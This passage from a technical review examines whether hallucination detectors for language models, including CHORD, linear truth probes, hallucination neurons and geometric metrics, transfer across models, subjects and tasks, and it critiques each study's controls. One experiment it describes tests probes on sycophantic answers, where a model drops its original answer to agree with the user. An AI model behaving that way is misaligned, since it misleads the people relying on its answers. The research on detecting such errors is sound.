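Deng and colleagues looked for a form of the information that doesn't depend on those coordinates. They tried distances between hidden states, because two models may arrange the same tokens similarly even if their axes differ. In a preliminary test, they compared each answer's ten nearest neighbours among 5,000 answers in two models. With raw hidden states, 3% to 11% of the neighbours were the same, compared with 0.2% by chance. Summaries weighted by the distances between tokens raised this to between 17% and 30%. A classifier trained on one model's summaries had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.67 on another's, while one trained on raw hidden states had 0.47 to 0.52.

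Their full method, CHORD, works as follows:

1. Spread each hidden state over a vector of common length, filling the gaps with zeros, and cut the vector into blocks.
2. Make a graph with a node for each combination of selected layer, token and block.
3. Describe every pair of nodes by their relative positions, cosine similarity and distance.
4. Let an attention network combine the nodes using these descriptions, and classify the answer.
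5. During training, repeatedly hold out one of the source models and favour changes that also help on it. This is a form of meta-learning.

The main test trained each detector on two model families and applied it to a third. It covered eight Llama, Qwen and Ministral models and seven datasets, including trivia, mathematics and programming. InterrogateLLM, which tries to reconstruct the question from the answer, needs no training.

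| Detector | Average AUROC on the unseen family |
|---|---|
| Three probes and LapEigvals | 0.50–0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 |
| InterrogateLLM | 0.715 |
| CHORD without relation-aware attention | 0.708 |
| CHORD without meta-learning | 0.727 |
| CHORD | 0.804 |

CHORD had the highest score in all 56 combinations of model and dataset. LapEigvals scored at chance level even though it uses attention graphs, so a graph alone was not enough. Attention heads, like the entries of a hidden state, have no fixed counterpart in another model. CHORD's relational attention added almost 10 points, but the version without it was already about 19 points above the ordinary probes. Most of the improvement over those probes therefore doesn't require the relations between nodes.

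Deng and colleagues then kept the model fixed and instead tested the detectors on a dataset left out of training. The ordinary training-based detectors averaged 0.64 to 0.68, and CHORD averaged 0.78. The ordinary detectors partly recovered, which supports the mismatched-coordinates explanation, although the training data also differed between the two experiments.

Two controls would make CHORD's results easier to interpret. The first is a classifier trained on the questions alone. In the preliminary test, as the researchers describe it, the source and target models answer the same questions. Models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so a detector could score higher by recognising the question rather than the error, and this classifier would measure that effect. The second control would keep the original reader and give it the new model's answers. The fixed-reader studies suggest that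 this might work nearly as well, and unlike CHORD, it doesn't need access to the new model's hidden states.

### Which generations of models?

The six models that wrote the text in RAGTruth date from 2023, so both *Evidence Graph Consistency* and *Grounding Probes* cover only that generation. The models in the study of invented details date from 2024 and early 2025, and Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 date from 2025. *CHORD* tests the newest models, Ministral 3 and Qwen 3.5, and dates the reports on them to 2026. On answers by Qwen 3.5 35B, CHORD averaged 0.81 and the best ordinary probe averaged 0.52. This is the only result here for a Qwen model from 2026, and the model reading the answers changed along with the model writing them. None of these studies kept the reading model fixed and tested it on text by the leading commercial models of 2026.

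The effect of model size is also uncertain. Obeso and colleagues found that text written by larger models was harder to check, whereas CHORD's AUROC rose from 0.79 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.83 for Llama 3.3 70B. The two findings don't conflict, because in CHORD the model that writes the text also reads it, so the writer and the reader get larger together.

Testing a detector on a better model also takes more labelling, because the model makes fewer errors. GPT-4 hallucinated in 4.4% of its answers in Shen's data, so collecting 100 hallucinated answers would require labelling about 2,300 answers. With 100 hallucinated answers, the standard error of an uninformative detector's AUROC would be about 0.03, compared with 0.12 for the roughly six in Shen's test set.

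## Do the differences hold across subjects and tasks?

A probe that works on a model's answers about history may fail on the same model's answers about medicine. In most such tests, detectors lose much of their accuracy on a new task, and in one study covering six subjects they kept only about a fifth of their advantage over guessing. But other experiments found a direction in a model's hidden states that separates true from false statements in both arithmetic and geography. The results conflict partly because other things change along with the subject, such as the question format and the source of the false answers.

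### Reading a transfer matrix

To measure transfer, researchers train a separate detector on each subject and test every detector on all of them. The results form a transfer matrix. The AUROC values in this example are invented:

| Trained on | Tested on history | Tested on law | Tested on medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Law | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Medicine | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

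The detectors average 0.82 on their own subjects (the diagonal) and 0.60 on the others, a transfer gap of 0.22. However, the history and law detectors work almost as well on each other's subject as on their own. The medicine detector ranks law answers slightly worse than guessing would (0.45).

A linear probe scores a hidden state **h** by computing **w** · **h**, where the learned weights **w** define a direction. If the cosine between two probes' weights is zero, the directions are orthogonal, and moving a hidden state along one doesn't change the other probe's score. Two random directions in *d* dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(π*d*)), which is 0.013 for 4,000 dimensions. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore well above chance, although the directions are still 84 degrees apart.

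Probes with orthogonal weight vectors can still produce similar scores. Suppose two entries in a hidden state have a correlation of 0.9. A probe that uses only the first entry has weights (1, 0), and one that uses only the second has weights (0, 1). The cosine between these weight vectors is zero, but the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.9, so they rank most answers similarly.

### Seven sets of questions

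Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven question sets. Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers, and a language model labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Probes for three sets of general factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) transferred to one another. Probes for biology (BioASQ) and mathematics (SVAMP and GSM8K) did not transfer well to other subjects.

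Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, but the cosine between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes was above 0.7. "Orthogonal" is a loose description, because a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and is nearly 40 times the average for random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions. Probes with higher cosines transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59, but the cosine accounts for only 35% of the variation in transfer.

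More varied training data did not solve the problem. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. The best weighted sum of the six separate probes also did worse than the probe trained on the seventh task, as did a larger classifier that combined 16 small networks.

However, a single probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the seven specialised ones. Adding the specialised probes' weights together worked about as well. One direction can therefore work for many tasks if the training data includes all of them, perhaps because it combines several separate signals. The researchers could not find a direction that worked equally well on a task absent from training.

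They also tried to set a threshold that would catch at least 70% of wrong answers on an unseen task, using conformal calibration, the technique Sinha used to guarantee coverage. The table restates their results as coverage and false positive rate, averaged over the tasks:

| Threshold | Coverage | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 66% | 48% |
| Standard calibration | 75% | 44% |
| Calibration designed for new tasks | 91% | 76% |

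Only the last method reliably met the target, but it rejected three-quarters of the correct answers. With the default threshold, at least 69% of wrong answers went undetected in the worst fifth of tests.

### Neurons that predict errors

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, studied individual neurons in the model's MLP layers. Earlier research had found that fewer than 0.1% of these neurons were enough to predict hallucinations on general-knowledge questions. Vaddi and Vaddi measured each neuron's contribution as its activation multiplied by the length of its output weights. They then trained a logistic regression that selects a small number of neurons, using 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. The table gives the average AUROC for five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters:

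| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

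The detectors average 0.783 on their own subject and 0.563 on other subjects. The paper describes this as a loss of about 28%, but guessing scores 0.5, so the detectors lost 78% of their advantage over guessing. Code is difficult even for its own detector, but it doesn't explain the gap, which grows slightly, from 0.220 to 0.234, when code is left out. All five models showed a gap, from 0.160 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.294 for Phi 3.5.

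The exception is transfer between law and science, which worked especially well for Mistral 7B (0.873 in one direction and 0.845 in the other). Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both subjects require structured logical reasoning. A simpler explanation is that both datasets are multiple-choice.

The six tasks differ in much more than subject, including their format. The financial task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence, the moral task is to judge behaviour, and the code task is to find security flaws. Errors on these tasks are not hallucinations in the usual sense. The study therefore shows that the detectors do not transfer between six quite different tasks, but not that a change of subject alone would have the same effect.

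Some detectors scored far below chance when transferred to another subject. For example, Nemotron 4B's code detector had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that some neurons predict errors in one subject and correct answers in another. A bias towards certain answers could have the same effect. If a model answers "yes" too often about code and "no" too often about morality, a classifier that learned to associate "yes" with errors in code would rank the moral answers backwards. Some of the extreme values may also be noise, because the tests contained only 26 to 264 answers. With 26 answers split evenly between correct and incorrect, the standard error of an uninformative detector's AUROC is 0.115.

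When the researchers retrained a classifier with different random seeds, it selected partly different neurons. On average, only 47% of the neurons selected in either of two runs were selected in both. Low overlap between subjects is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms. The same caution applies to Azizian and colleagues' finding that probes restricted to a few entries of the hidden state mostly used different entries for different tasks.

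Switching off the selected neurons changed the hallucination rate by only 0.2 percentage points, so these neurons seem to be markers of error rather than its cause.

### Mean shifts in three datasets

The average hidden state of false answers minus that of true ones is the mean shift. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, calculated it for TruthfulQA, the dialogue part of HaluEval, and FaithDial, a set of conversations labelled for faithfulness to a source. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B read the supplied true and false answers instead of writing their own. The highest cosine between two datasets' mean shifts was 0.154. The table gives average absolute values:

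| Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.013 |
| HaluEval and FaithDial | 0.087 |
| TruthfulQA and HaluEval | 0.125 |
| TruthfulQA and FaithDial | 0.138 |
| Two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories | 0.849 |
| TruthfulQA, supplied answers and Qwen's own answers | 0.095 |

The researchers used the two halves of TruthfulQA to test whether the low cosines come from artefacts in the datasets. The mean shift is similar in both halves, so they argue that different datasets contain different types of hallucination, each with its own direction. But the same people wrote both halves by the same method, so the halves should share any artefacts. Either explanation would therefore produce a high cosine within TruthfulQA and low cosines between datasets.

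The test gives some evidence that the differences hold across subjects, because the two halves cover different categories of question and their mean shifts are nearly parallel. Changing the dataset affects the shift far more than changing the category within it.

The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the researchers' explanation. In a pilot with 817 TruthfulQA examples, they applied the mean shift computed from supplied answers to answers that Qwen wrote. AUROC was 0.477, compared with 0.943 for a probe trained and tested on supplied answers. Both tests used the same benchmark, so a change of subject can't explain the failure. Lee and colleagues accept that their results apply only to supplied pairs of answers.

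Some evidence suggests that the direction is more than an artefact. Answer length alone had an AUROC of at most 0.61. Pushing Qwen's hidden states along the direction made its TruthfulQA answers less truthful, and removing the direction made them more truthful. Both interventions used the dataset the direction came from, so they don't test whether it has the same effect on other datasets.

The study also argues that simple probes are enough. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights averaged an AUROC of 0.952, and adding a hidden layer changed AUROC by at most 0.002. CLAP, a more complex detector that combines layers with an attention network, reached 0.928. Using the mean shift alone gave 0.834, and Fisher discriminant analysis, which also accounts for the spread of the hidden states, gave 0.920.

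Lee and colleagues also report that removing the mean shift reduced AUROC to 0.499, but a linear probe is almost guaranteed to fail after that change. Once the two groups have the same average hidden state, every weighted sum of the hidden state's entries has the same average in both groups, which leaves the probe nothing to learn.

A simple probe still needs many labels to adapt to a new dataset. With 500 labelled examples from the new dataset, Mistral probes scored between 0.64 and 0.75, compared with about 0.93 for probes trained fully on it.

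### Evidence for a shared truth direction

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found that probes transferred better when trained on more varied data. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on that dataset and 54% accurate on eight others, where guessing gives 50%. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on unseen kinds of task to about 70%. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, since about ten examples per dataset were enough for good results.

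That result is better evidence of a shared signal than success on tasks included in training. But GPT-4 wrote many of the false answers for both the training and the test tasks, so the shared signal may partly be GPT-4's style. The result was also only modestly better than the 63% from asking the model whether an answer was correct.

A small change in wording, such as adding "not", can reverse a probe's predictions. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" may fail on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found one direction that separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated, and another that reverses with negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two.

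*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that this mixture depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning it ranked the false statement above the true one in almost every pair. The probe may have learned whether the city and country match, which makes an affirmative statement true but a negated one false. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues analysed, the two directions were about equally strong. By the middle layers, the general truth direction dominated, and the probe worked on both kinds of statement.

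Poulis and colleagues also varied the subject and the difficulty separately. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three tasks about cities, and 1.00 when the prompt asked the model to judge whether the statement was correct. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on such lists. The probes therefore transferred from arithmetic to geography, but not to the harder counting task within geography. The harder statements were also longer, which may explain part of the failure.

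The prompt also affected the learned direction. Probes trained on the same simple statements about cities, with and without the question "Is the following correct?", were almost orthogonal. A low cosine similarity between probes trained on different datasets can therefore come from the prompt alone.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the conflicting results. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on statements from five domains: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one domain transferred well to the others but failed (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic answers, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together, including sycophancy, did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and domain-specific truth directions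 coexist, so poor transfer between two domains doesn't rule out a shared direction.

Joint training is only limited evidence for a shared signal, though, because the probe has seen every domain it is tested on. The probe could be combining separate signals, as the seven-task experiment suggests. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why the general direction failed to improve the model's answers. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along that direction made it slightly less likely to prefer correct answers, while steering it along most of the specific directions made it slightly more likely.

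Their study also explains why ordinary cosines can mislead. They replaced the ordinary cosine with a version weighted by **Σ**, the covariance of the test data:

cos_Σ(**w**_A, **w**_B) = (**w**_Aᵀ **Σ** **w**_B) / √((**w**_Aᵀ **Σ** **w**_A)(**w**_Bᵀ **Σ** **w**_B))

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In the two-entry example above, it is 0.9, although the ordinary cosine is zero. The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

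The close fit follows partly from how the measure is defined. If **w**_B is the Fisher direction for the new domain and **Σ** is the covariance within the true and false groups, the weighted cosine equals *d*_A/*d*_B, where *d*_A and *d*_B are the separations, in standard deviations, that the transferred probe and the domain's own probe achieve there. The measure also requires a probe trained on labels from the new domain, so it can't predict transfer without them. Still, it shows that low cosines alone can't establish that two tasks use different signals. The poor transfer that Azizian and colleagues measured directly is stronger evidence of a difference.

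Poulis and colleagues distinguish between recognising whether a statement in the prompt is true and recognising whether the model's own answer is correct. Most of the statements in these experiments express facts that Llama has probably learned, such as that Paris is in France, whereas many hallucinations occur because the model hasn't learned the answer. A direction that works on familiar facts may be of little use for detecting those errors.

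### What three geometric statistics respond to

A detector that needs no trained direction can still be sensitive to the subject. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested three statistics of Llama 3.1 8B's computation:

- Hidden score measures how widely the hidden states of a text's *m* tokens spread. It is (1/*m*) Σ ln λᵢ, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of dot products between the hidden states.
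- Matrix entropy measures how evenly that spread is distributed. Like kernel language entropy, it is −Σ *q*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ, where the *q*ᵢ are the eigenvalues scaled to sum to 1.
- Attention score is the average logarithm of the attention that each token gives itself.

If two tokens have hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), both eigenvalues are 1, so the hidden score is 0 and the matrix entropy is 0.69. If the second state is (0.8, 0.6) instead, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, which gives a hidden score of −0.51 and an entropy of 0.33. Both statistics fall as the hidden states become more alike.

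The researchers generated numerical questions about multiplication, the dates of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. One correct response was "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They then changed one property at a time and gave the result to Llama as input. The table gives AUROC for the strongest version of each change, with all three subjects mixed. A value near 0 means the statistic is almost always lower for the altered response.

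| Property | Change | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Confidence | Added "probably" or "maybe" | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Relevance | Answered a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Coherence | Repeated with conflicting numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Completeness | Ended early | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

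Wrong numbers were the hardest change to detect. The hidden score and attention score change strongly for irrelevant and incomplete responses, while matrix entropy changes for incoherent ones. No single threshold on the hidden score could flag both irrelevant and incoherent responses, because the score rises for one and falls for the other.

Text length may explain some of this pattern. The entropy of *m* eigenvalues can't exceed ln *m*, so a response repeated several times can reach a higher matrix entropy than a short one. For arithmetic, matrix entropy had an AUROC of 0.99 on the repeated responses and 0.00 on the shortened ones, as a measure of length would. Repeating a statement without contradicting it would be a useful control.

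### A correction for the subject

The statistics detected wrong numbers much better in some subjects than in others. The first four columns of results use the largest errors and the last two use the smallest:

| Statistic | Arithmetic | History | Counting | Mixed | Mixed, smallest errors | The same, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
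| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.89 |

Except in the last column, each value comes from the layer with the highest AUROC on the same data, so the weakest results may be no better than chance.

Mixing subjects lowers AUROC because each subject has its own typical score. Suppose a correct history answer scores 2 and a false one 3, while a correct arithmetic answer scores 5 and a false one 6. The statistic separates correct from false answers perfectly within each subject, but the false history answer scores lower than the correct arithmetic one, so AUROC on the mixture is 3/4. Unlike a probe that has learned the wrong direction, this statistic still works within each subject and needs only a correction for each subject's typical score.

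Yeats and colleagues make the correction by comparing each response with altered versions of itself. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the stated number, calculate the statistic for each version, and compute

*f*\* = (*f* − μ) / σ

where *f* is the statistic for the original response, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the altered ones. If the original scores 4.0 and the altered versions average 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, *f*\* is −2. A correct answer should score lower than its altered versions, whatever the subject. This raised AUROC on the smallest errors by 34 points for attention score and about 40 for the other two.

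The comparison also controls for wording and length, because the versions differ only in the number. But if the stated answer is wrong by 1, 2 or 5, one of the altered versions is the correct answer, which could make the smallest errors unusually easy to detect. This can't be the whole explanation, because normalised hidden scores also separate larger errors well in the researchers' charts. A useful baseline would check whether the model assigns the stated number a higher probability than its neighbours.

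The method requires reading each response seven times instead of once. It also requires locating the answer and generating suitable alternatives, which is easy for a number but harder for a biography. The experiments cover only one model and only numerical answers in a fixed sentence.

### From hidden states to embeddings and graphs

All of these experiments used a language model's hidden states, neurons or attention weights. None tested semantic graphs or embeddings of the finished text, so their accuracy figures don't apply to those methods.

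Typical scores probably vary with the subject in text embeddings too. In Azizian and colleagues' charts, hidden states cluster mainly by task and only secondarily by whether the answer is right. Encoders learn to place texts by topic, so subject should dominate their embeddings at least as much. Marín's directional index fell to chance when the reference direction came from another benchmark, which is consistent with this. The evidence for a shared truth direction applies less readily to text embeddings, because little in an encoder's training would lead it to represent truth.

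Attention graphs are closer to hidden states because the same computation produces both. CHARM lost 9 to 11 points when it moved between two document-based tasks, and the grounding probes kept some accuracy when they moved from RAGTruth to HaluEval. Both check whether a source supports the answer, and that relation may vary less across subjects than the knowledge needed to recognise a factual error.

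Methods that compare sampled answers, or check extracted triples against a source, usually don't rely on a trained direction that could fail to transfer, but their typical scores can still vary with the subject. Correct answers to "In what year did the war end?" should nearly all match, while correct answers to "Why did the war end?" may emphasise different causes. A threshold chosen on questions about dates could then flag many correct explanations as hallucinations.
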